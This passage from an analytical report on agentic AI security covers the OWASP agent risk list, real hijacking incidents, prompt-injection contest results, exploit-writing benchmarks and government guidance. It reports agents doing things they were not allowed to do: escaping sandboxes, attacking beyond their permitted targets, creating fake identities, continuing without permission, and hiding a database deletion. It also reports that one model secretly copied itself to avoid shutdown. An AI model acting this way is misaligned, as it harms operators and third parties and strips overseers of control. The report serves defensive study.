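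Three entries cover what an agent takes in. ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, is prompt injection that changes what the agent is trying to do. For instance, a user asks an office assistant for a summary, and hidden text in an email thread makes it send old messages and attachments to an outsider. ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers the tools, models and other agents that an agent loads as it works and trusts without checking. ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers false information that an agent keeps and acts on later, perhaps weeks after the attack.

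Another three are about what the agent does. ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, applies when an agent does harm with tools it has permission to use. In Sotiropoulos's example, someone asks an agent to clear out old records, and an attacker's text leads it to treat current records as old. ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, applies when an agent has or inherits authority it shouldn't have. For example, a powerful credential might leak from one agent to a less privileged one, and an attacker might then use the second agent to delete a company's private code. Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a confused deputy, Hardy's term from 1988. ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, applies when an agent writes or runs unsafe code. In the example, an early agent called Auto-GPT ran an attacker's code and gave that code access to the computer outside the agent's isolated environment.

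ASI07 and ASI08 matter mostly when agents work together. ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, covers messages that an attacker forges, alters or replays, for example through a fake agent that the others accept as genuine. ASI08, Cascading Failures, covers errors that spread, such as when a monitoring agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack and the agents that depend on it shut down healthy systems.

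ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, concerns people who rely too heavily on an agent. In Sotiropoulos's example, which would also fit the furniture company, an assistant with a poisoned memory reports that a supplier's payment has passed the policy checks, and a finance worker approves the fraudulent payment. The last entry, ASI10, is Rogue Agents.

In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, though they insist that the entries are "not theoretical risks". Not all six incidents are known to have caused harm. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They classed EchoLeak, the email attack behind the ASI01 example, as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

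Alongside the entries, OWASP recommends a principle called least agency. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege would limit the invoice agent to the ledger and one payment account, and least agency would also limit what it decides alone. The agent could match invoices to orders and prepare payments for a clerk to release. When an invoice matches an order exactly, a simple program without a language model could do the whole job. Limiting autonomy reduces the harm from both hijacking and uninstructed actions. But autonomy is hard to measure, because an auditor can list an agent's permissions but has no comparable way to list how freely it can choose its next step.

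Cisco, which has its own framework, criticised the OWASP list in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025). It objected that ten prominent risks give an incomplete picture, with little about the stages of a system's life, and that the entries are hard to turn into controls. The second objection is more serious than the first, which applies to any top ten. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Jha and colleagues (2026) nevertheless matched entries with controls for coding agents, such as filters on incoming content for ASI01 and an isolated environment for ASI03. They found no control for ASI10 and ruled it out of scope.

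### Causes and victims

Here is how the ten entries sort by cause, with the party that suffers in OWASP's own examples:

| Entry | Cause | Who suffers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hijacking | Operator, whose emails leak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Hijacking; the mechanism also fits uninstructed action | Operator, who loses records |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Hijacking; the mechanism also fits uninstructed action | Operator, whose private code the attacker exposes or deletes |
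| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Hijacking | Operator, who loses code or data |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Hijacking; the mechanism also fits uninstructed action | Operator, whose computer the attacker enters |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Hijacking | User, who gets false answers |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Hijacking, possibly through an attacker-operated agent | Operator of the deceived agents |
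| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Hijacking or uninstructed action | Operator, whose systems shut down |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Hijacking | Operator, who pays a fraudster |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Hijacking or uninstructed action | Operator or user, who loses a database |

Every entry covers some form of hijacking. ASI02, ASI03 and ASI05 can also apply without an attacker, because an agent may choose a harmful tool, pick up a stray credential or write dangerous code by mistake. But only ASI08 and ASI10 include examples in which the agent may go wrong by itself.

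None of the examples has a third party as its victim. Outside organisations appear mostly under ASI04, as a source of danger to the operator. ASI08 is the category most likely to cover harm to outsiders, since a failure could spread from one company's agents to another's, but its example is of an operator causing its own outage.

The list covers attacker-operated agents only when they enter someone else's system, like the fake peer agent in ASI07. None of the ten entries would help a company stop criminals from using its model, or help a business defend itself against an agent it has no connection with.

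In a rough test of the list's breadth, Kumar and colleagues judged 451 of their 487 records to be within its scope and assigned each of these to at least one entry. But they designed their rules to leave no in-scope record unassigned, so this is limited evidence of breadth, and they caution that full coverage doesn't validate the mapping. The entries also overlap heavily, with 350 records assigned to more than one. A company could therefore use the list to look up similar incidents, but it would learn little about which risk is greatest by counting the records under each entry.

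### What counts as a rogue agent

One would expect ASI10 to cover uninstructed action, which is not a marginal case, since 92 of the records that Kumar and colleagues collected had no adversary. But OWASP's descriptions of the entry are inconsistent. The release candidate refers to "compromised or malicious agents", which suggests that someone must have attacked them or built them to be malicious. Sotiropoulos later describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" and includes behavioural drift among the causes. The launch post mentions misalignment, concealment and self-directed action without referring to an attacker.

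The main example also has no attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit deleted a production database during a freeze on changes, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Sotiropoulos attributes the deletion to a maintenance task that the agent had made up, and cites Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent then hid what it had done.

Security companies that explain the entry to customers show the same split. Snyk's training lesson *Rogue agents* defines them as "malicious or compromised", but its real-world comparison is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a faulty software update, not an attack. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes agents that game the measure of their success. Both it and Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* mention an agent that deletes backups to cut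 costs. Jha and colleagues read the entry much more narrowly, as requiring an agent that operates undetected across an environment for a long time. They therefore excluded coding agents that work on a single system, although the agent in OWASP's own example was a coding agent.

ASI10 does cover uninstructed action, but mainly when the agent looks like it is betraying its operator. Snyk's lesson explains that the entry covers what happens after an agent begins to drift, not the intrusion that may have caused it. This sensibly avoids repeating ASI01 and lets an operator use the entry before knowing the cause. The entry fits less well when an agent oversteps once, openly, while doing the job it was given, because that agent hasn't drifted from its goal.

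Kumar and colleagues extend ASI10 in another way. Their coding rule includes agents operated by an adversary, although OWASP's descriptions focus on agents inside the system being defended. This is convenient for a registry, where every record needs a category, but it doesn't help victims much because they can't monitor or switch off someone else's agent.

### The invoice agent against the list

The list works best on the stranger's invoice with hidden instructions. ASI01 covers the agent's adoption of the stranger's goal. ASI02 covers both the payment and the emails to suppliers, since the agent has permission to pay and to write. If the invoice also leaves a false bank account in the agent's notes, ASI06 applies. If the furniture company requires a clerk to approve each new payee, ASI09 covers the risk that the agent assures the clerk it has already checked. A security team that followed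 these entries would be well placed to protect the company's money. Preventing the hijacking would also benefit the suppliers, but if the team failed to prevent it, no entry would prompt anyone to warn them about the emails.

The list barely covers a fraudster whose agent sends forged invoices to a thousand firms. The ten entries could at most help the fraudster keep that agent reliable. They help a firm that receives the invoices in some cases: ASI01 applies if an invoice contains hidden instructions for the firm's own agent, and ASI09 applies if that agent wrongly reports that the invoice is genuine. But an ordinary forgery that fools a human clerk does not exploit a weakness in the firm's agents. The firm needs the same payment checks it needed before AI, and probably more of them, because the fraudster can now reply to a thousand accounts departments at once.

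In the remaining story, the clerk wants all invoices cleared by Friday and the agent logs in to a supplier's system with a password from an old email. ASI03 fits this story better than ASI10, since the agent is pursuing the clerk's goal and isn't concealing anything. Sotiropoulos notes that agents often reuse credentials they come across in their context or memory, even when nobody meant to pass them on, as the invoice agent did. His slides recommend tying credentials to a particular workflow, but a company can do that only with credentials it issues, and the supplier issued this one. Least agency would be more useful here, because an agent that had to stop and ask whenever a delivery note was missing would have no reason to look for a password.

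### Wider frameworks, and OWASP in 2026

MAAIS, a multilayer framework that Arora and Hastings published in December 2025, adds accountability to the traditional aims of information security, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The three 2025 frameworks discussed earlier treat accountability lightly. Under MAAIS, being unable to establish who was responsible for an agent's action is a security failure in itself.

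*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) proposed the 4C framework, which compares groups of agents to human societies. Its four parts are Core (the systems an agent runs on), Connection (how agents communicate and decide whom to trust), Cognition (how they form beliefs and goals) and Compliance (whether they stay within legal, ethical and institutional limits). Its main addition is harm that arises between agents. If one agent misreads a log and others repeat its summary, the error can look like a consensus, even with no attacker and no faulty component. Compliance could also cover third parties, because laws and ethical rules protect people who have no contract with an agent's operator. So far, 4C is a way of organising the subject, and a company would need much more detail to work from it.

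OWASP has moved towards limiting what AI systems can do on their own. On 3 August 2026, it issued a new edition of its separate list of risks for language models. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth. Because excessive agency includes a model's own mistakes, the new ranking gives more weight to actions nobody told the model to take than the agentic list does.

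The new ranking was also the first to draw on recorded incidents. The 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the result, and practitioners' opinions for the rest. The change in rank is therefore better evidence of what worries specialists than of how often such failures occur. Steve Wilson, an executive at the security company Exabeam who co-led the work, recommends two measures close to least agency, namely read-only tools where possible and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

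The newest of these documents, OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, came out on 10 November 2026. This technical guide for developers, security architects and defenders covers agents' design, identities and permissions, protection while they run, the supply chain and testing. It explains how to build a system that withstands the kinds of risks listed in the Top 10, which partly answers Cisco's complaint about controls. Its intended readers are still the people responsible for the agent. Two weeks earlier, OWASP had released a new edition of a separate guide on how language models generate exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. OWASP now works on both attacks on agents and hacking by AI, but still treats them as separate subjects in its publications.

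## Recorded attacks and test results in both directions

The lists of risks in the 2025 frameworks are based mainly on published research and specialists' opinions. More evidence is now available, but it is uneven. Researchers have measured the hijacking of agents in large tests, but few confirmed victims are publicly known. Anthropic has described an espionage campaign in which the attackers operated an agent, but outsiders can check little of its account. Most measurements of actions agents take without instruction come from the companies that developed the models.

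### Two hijackings of real products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions from their emails, files and chats. Aim Security, which found the flaw, made it public in June 2025. An outsider could have sent a worker a single email and extracted confidential material that Copilot had access to, without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

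Microsoft relied on filters for injected instructions to stop an outsider's email from influencing what Copilot did with a company's internal documents, and the filters failed. The furniture company would take the same risk if it let its invoice agent read a stranger's invoice and the full ledger in one session, with only a filter to stop the invoice from influencing what the agent did with the ledger.

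In July 2025, an outsider inserted instructions into the public repository for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The instructions told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then shipped them in an official update to an extension with nearly a million installations. The company later said that an error had kept the inserted code from running and that no customer had lost anything. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the code was defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security.

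The instructions reached these users in a routine update from Amazon, the agent's supplier, so a filter on incoming documents would not have helped. The users had assumed Amazon reviewed everything in an official release.

Neither incident has a confirmed victim, so both are better evidence of access than of damage. But in Amazon's case, damage was avoided only because the attacker either made a mistake or chose to hold back.

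### How often hijacking attempts succeed

Hijacking rates depend heavily on whether attackers can adapt to the target model. In early 2025, CAISI reported tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack from an existing collection worked 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack written for this model worked 81%. Allowing 25 tries at each task instead of one also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

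The larger tests since then have let attackers adapt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025) describes a public contest to make agents break their operators' policies, for example by giving out private data or carrying out illicit financial transactions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest limited to instructions hidden in outside material. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents as the attackers.

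| Test | Targets | Attempts | Successes | How attackers could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 22 agents, 44 scenarios | 1.8 million | Over 60,000, or about 3% of attempts | Contestants could revise their attacks |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, 41 scenarios | About 272,000 | 8,648, or about 3% of attempts | Contestants saw the agent's response and could try again |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 7 models, 100 scenarios | Up to 320 per scenario | 34–99% of scenarios, depending on the model | Agents saw a score for each attempt and shared notes |

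The last row counts scenarios in which any attempt worked, so its percentages aren't comparable with those above it.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the contestant write part of one document that the agent would read. Contestants knew which harmful action they had to cause and could see the conversation up to that point. In nearly all scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing the attack, since many users read nothing else.

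Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant, with 8.5%. Even at 0.5% per attempt, contestants found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successful attacks against every model kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace. If the 0.5% rate held for the furniture company, a stranger who sent 200 different malicious invoices could expect about one to work.

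Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this type, because real attackers usually know much less about the agent's conversation and tools. That is a fair reason to expect lower rates in practice, but the averages also include many attempts by inexperienced contestants, and a few skilled ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. A skilled attacker with good information might do considerably better than the average. The contest also gave the agent only one turn, so attackers could not influence it over a longer exchange.

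Attackers may not need to know which model a company uses. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which discusses the same data, reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance, and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

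The contest measured harm from the user's point of view, counting only actions that the user clearly wouldn't want. Its success rates are therefore little help in judging harm to people outside the conversation, such as suppliers who receive messages from a hijacked agent. CAISI tested such a case in a separate evaluation and found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to trick into sending phishing emails than leading US models were.

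Newer models resist the old attacks much better. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the contest's attacks work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To find out whether the problem was solved, they had 16 agents in eight teams search for new attacks. In each scenario, the agents looked for a text that would make the target call a particular tool, unrelated to its task, with almost exactly the specified details.

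With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the agents hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash and three downloadable models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) in 99 of 100 scenarios each. They hijacked Gemini 3.7 Flash in 94, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90, and Argon itself in 34.

Argon's result depended on both the number of tries and the strength of the attacker. Attacks on it succeeded in only 13 scenarios within the first 150 tries. With earlier Gemini models as the attacker, the same number of tries had almost no success. A model that seems nearly immune today may therefore become vulnerable simply because attackers get a better model.

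There are reasons to expect lower rates in practice. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless target actions, such as logging someone's vital signs while booking a tutor, to test whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions rather than whether it recognises dangerous instructions. A model might be more wary of paying a stranger. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models. Few attackers could make 320 scored attempts on one company's agent without anyone noticing, although they could practise on their own copy of the same model.

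In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's defences on. Attackers running on GLM-5.3 had up to 25 tries in each of 80 older scenarios and hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of them. That is far below 99 out of 100, but this test used a weaker attacker, fewer tries and different scenarios, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the defences.

OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful for choosing between the two models, but the furniture company can't use it to work out how many malicious invoices would get through.

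### An espionage campaign with Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

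The main mistaken assumption was that the model would detect an attack and refuse to take part. The operators had presented their work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

Several security specialists were sceptical. Anthropic didn't publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up passwords, so the operators had to check its results.

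The figure of 80–90% is also hard to interpret. An agent that sends thousands of requests, often several per second, will account for most of the activity by almost any count, even if a person makes every important decision. It would be more useful to know how many extra people the group would have needed without the agent, but Anthropic's estimate doesn't include this. There is less reason to doubt the basic claim that attackers ran an agent against real organisations. Criminals have since used ready-made agent toolkits too, and these have prompted an official warning.

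### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic's systems

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

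Despite their difference in tone, the two lists could both be accurate, because salary records and internal messages can leak without any model weights or source code leaking. The security startup benefits from presenting the intrusion as dramatic, and its target from presenting it as minor. Both companies agree that the agents got in, so this is better evidence than the espionage report on that narrow point.

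The assumption that an outside supplier's software was secure enough to connect to internal systems was an ordinary one, and it failed without any of Anthropic's own agents having to malfunction.

### ExploitGym and later tests of hacking ability

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents succeed against a given piece of software, which can't be learned from incidents. Agents had to turn each of 898 known flaws from real programs into a working attack. Of these flaws, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

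The agent received the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. To succeed, it had to run code that it had no permission to run and thereby retrieve a secret string. An AI judge then checked that the attack really used the assigned flaw. Each agent had one attempt of two hours per task, with the usual protections on the target switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with those protections on:

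| Model | Solved out of 898 | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The right-hand column is closer to what an attacker would face. Established protections stopped most of the attacks, including about 70% of those by Mythos Preview, which is encouraging for defenders who keep them enabled. But an agent got past some of these protections within two hours, even though they took decades of research to develop.

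The results may understate what the models could do. When Mythos Preview had six hours per task, it was still finding new exploits after two hours, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. On the other hand, the agents started from a known flaw and didn't have to find one.

The developers' filters were also off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent had used any tools. Their prompts were ordinary, however, and a determined attacker would try to disguise the request. Downloadable models run without such filters, and some are fairly capable. GLM-5.3, for example, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the same kind of skill, according to figures in the paper by Kurakin and colleagues.

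When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for the model, and it worked with the researchers behind ExploitGym and ExploitBench. The research group Epoch AI also found that older tests partly hid the model's lead, because several models already scored near the maximum.

Scores have risen quickly since the original study, in which Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks, or 17.5%. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the new model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, which ran with fewer safeguards than its public version. Some of the increase is due to more generous conditions, since OpenAI tested its two models without the two-hour limit or even a six-hour one. Time probably doesn't explain most of the gap between Astra and Sol, because both ran without the limit and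 Astra used far less text.

A model could also do well on known flaws because it had read about them in training. To check this, OpenAI built a test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% when Sol ran with fewer limits. The exact percentages mean little with so few flaws. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it couldn't have read about in training.

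Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware, without planted flaws or a set route to the goal. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Sol had done worse in each of the first three groups, with 14%, 15% and 17%. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough.

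OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework. The version OpenAI launched helps defenders review and patch code but refuses to write working exploits. Fraudsters would have to get past these restrictions, which may also inconvenience companies that trust their own staff.

### Autonomy in attack and defence

Attackers seem more willing than defenders to let an agent work unattended. *A Survey on Agentic Security*, whose revised version covers 274 papers, uses a four-step scale of autonomy that runs from only making recommendations to planning and acting from start to finish with little or no human involvement. It reports that offensive agents are generally more autonomous than defensive ones, most of which need a person's approval. Defensive agents that can act alone usually do low-risk work, such as sorting alerts.

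The survey attributes the difference to deliberate caution rather than lack of ability. Caution is reasonable because a defender's agent that guesses wrong might shut down its own company's servers, while an attacker's agent can often try again. But some studies in the survey suggest that ability is also a factor. Without hints, leading models did badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs. In attacks on a live company network, an agent system called ARTEMIS outperformed most of the human professionals in the study.

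The gap could matter because human approval takes time. If the furniture company's security agent must wait until Monday for a manager's permission to block an account, an intruder's agent can continue its attack all weekend. However, most of the agents in the survey are research systems. Their designers could give offensive agents more autonomy partly because the targets were practice machines, so the comparison may exaggerate how much autonomy real attackers allow.

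### Actions nobody asked for

ExploitGym also recorded agents that departed from their task. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. GPT-5.5 retrieved the string in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. Some agents came across an easier flaw nearby, and a few decided that the assigned one was useless and looked for others. This happened in a test environment and harmed nobody, but an agent that tries another route when the first is blocked resembles the invoice agent that logs in to the supplier's system when it can't get a delivery note.

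Anthropic measures a more serious version of this behaviour by putting a model in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut the model off from other systems, and weakening the barriers. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported the latest results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

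The fall from 39% is large, but the two newer models barely differ. The percentages apply to scenarios with weakened barriers, so they don't mean that Mythos 5.2 would overstep in 3.1% of everyday tasks. The improvement also may not carry over to real work. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a pre-release version considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

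OpenAI built a similar test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Astra's score of zero raises the question of how closely the test resembled its training. An amendment to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifies how the test relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face intrusion. Although Astra respected the boundary perfectly in that test, it crossed others in independent evaluations included in the same system card. Socket, a company that protects software supply chains, highlights these evaluations in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.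 Astra attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain free software and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

OpenAI also tested models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The failure rate was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. When a second automated system reviewed the agent's actions, Sol's rate fell to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. In this test, an operator who couldn't switch from Sol to Astra would have gained most of the same benefit by adding the reviewer.

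Agents sometimes overstep their limits in an effort to finish a task. The AI company Reflection tested its own model, Beam, and others for this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 scenarios in which an agent has a task and an unrelated opportunity to weaken some control over itself. Another model ran each scenario 20 times and graded the results.

Beam never resisted shutdown or disabled monitoring. But in one scenario, after learning that it would be permanently shut down before finishing its work, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could complete it. Beam didn't tell anyone, and in its reasoning it typically acknowledged that the transfer was against the rules. That scenario alone gave Beam a failure rate of about 30% in its group of tests. Several other models had a failure rate of zero in that group, in some cases only because they hadn't noticed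 that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A low failure rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model respects the rules, and more capable models may fail more often because they notice the interruption.

Tests can do harm if the barriers around them fail. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that models reached real systems during testing. Such tests assume that everything the model can reach is simulated or expendable. When that assumption is wrong, the test involves real systems whose owners never agreed to it and may not find out until the developer tells them.

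### The limits of the evidence

In September 2026, Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of threats to agents. They looked most closely at 22 that had tried out an attack and published code, data or other materials. They also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of which came from those same studies.

Most of the evidence Baek and colleagues reviewed concerned attacks through prompts, memory and tools, usually on a single agent. Much less of it covered attacks that persist or unfold over a long time, complicated groups of agents, or how agents and people affect each other. Few studies tested a defence against attackers who could adapt to it. The studies also defined success in different ways and often didn't record enough of what the agent did for others to reproduce the result. Baek and colleagues stress that these gaps describe the studies they selected, and that better evidence may exist elsewhere.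 However, *A Survey on Agentic Security* found a similar imbalance, with many benchmarks for malicious user requests and tool responses but few for messages between agents.

Much of what the 2025 frameworks added to older schemes has had little testing. ATFAA's belief loop, in which an agent takes its own false note as confirmation a month later, takes longer to develop than most experiments last. Tests of OWASP's entries on communication between agents and on cascading failures require several agents, and tests of its entry on misplaced trust require human participants. These threats may well be serious, but a company that ranked its risks by available test results would rank them too low because few researchers have measured them.

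Other gaps would remain even if researchers filled these. Contest results can be used to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the furniture company would also need to know how many people will try. An ExploitGym test ends once the agent has retrieved the secret string, whereas a real intruder has to stay hidden and find something worth taking while defenders respond. Tests of uninstructed action can miss situations their designers didn't think of, and OpenAI cautions in its amended system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

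Real incidents don't have these problems, but the public learns only of those that somebody notices and discloses. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign only because the attackers used its service instead of a downloaded model.

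## The allied governments' guidance and a scoring of sixteen frameworks, spring 2026

Industry specialists wrote most of the 2025 frameworks, and governments followed in spring 2026. On 1 May, six national agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls it the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of these five countries.

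The agencies give their strictest advice in the introduction, where they say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value.

Taken literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks would rule out the furniture company's invoice agent, since it can start payments. But the agencies also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend human approval for "high stakes actions", which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. They seem to expect many organisations to give agents riskier tasks than the guidance advises. CISA's (2026) announcement of the guidance did not list the restriction among its recommendations.

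### Five groups of risk

**Privilege risks** come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which gives the attacker the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

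**Design and configuration risks** come from insecure choices an organisation makes when building and setting up a system. For example, a customer support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component from an outside supplier, the agent keeps using sensitive account functions. Because the barriers between agents are weak, the attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

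**Behaviour risks** cover agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. In the main example, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider has no authority to order this. This example has a human attacker and would fit just as well under privilege risks. A shorter example is more useful because it involves no attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts, which meets the target but defeats its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming. The agencies also mention agents that misread vague instructions, behave differently during tests, or hide vulnerabilities they have found.

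**Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. For example, a small planning fault can make several agents hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then start producing false output, which others accept as true. One picks a malicious tool, whose instructions spread because the agents trust each other. There is some evidence that this trust is a weakness. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* cites an earlier study in which attacks that exploited trust between agents had a success rate of 82.4%, compared with 41.2% for direct prompt injection. A model that refuses a person's malicious request may carry out the same request from another agent.

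The agencies include "rogue agents" in this group, meaning compromised agents that mislead others. OWASP's entry of the same name also covers agents that go wrong by themselves, which the agencies treat as a behaviour risk. A company that uses both documents has to check which meaning applies.

**Accountability risks** arise when nobody can establish why something happened. For example, several agents might jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, with each making part of the decision and keeping separate logs. Recording everything only partly helps, because the logs of long chains of reasoning are large and repetitive. Rerunning the task may not help either, since an agent can act differently when given the same prompt.

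### Permissions, approvals and unexpected behaviour

ASD's ACSC and its partners group their controls by stage (design, development, deployment and operation) and indicate whether each stage mainly concerns developers, vendors or operators. Many of the controls deal with identity and permissions. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the organisation should keep a registry of the agents it trusts. It should issue powerful credentials only when an agent needs them and recheck authorisation at every request. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs.

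These measures would limit what an attacker could do with the purchasing agent or the support agent. They would be less effective against the stranger's invoice, because the invoice agent has permission to pay.

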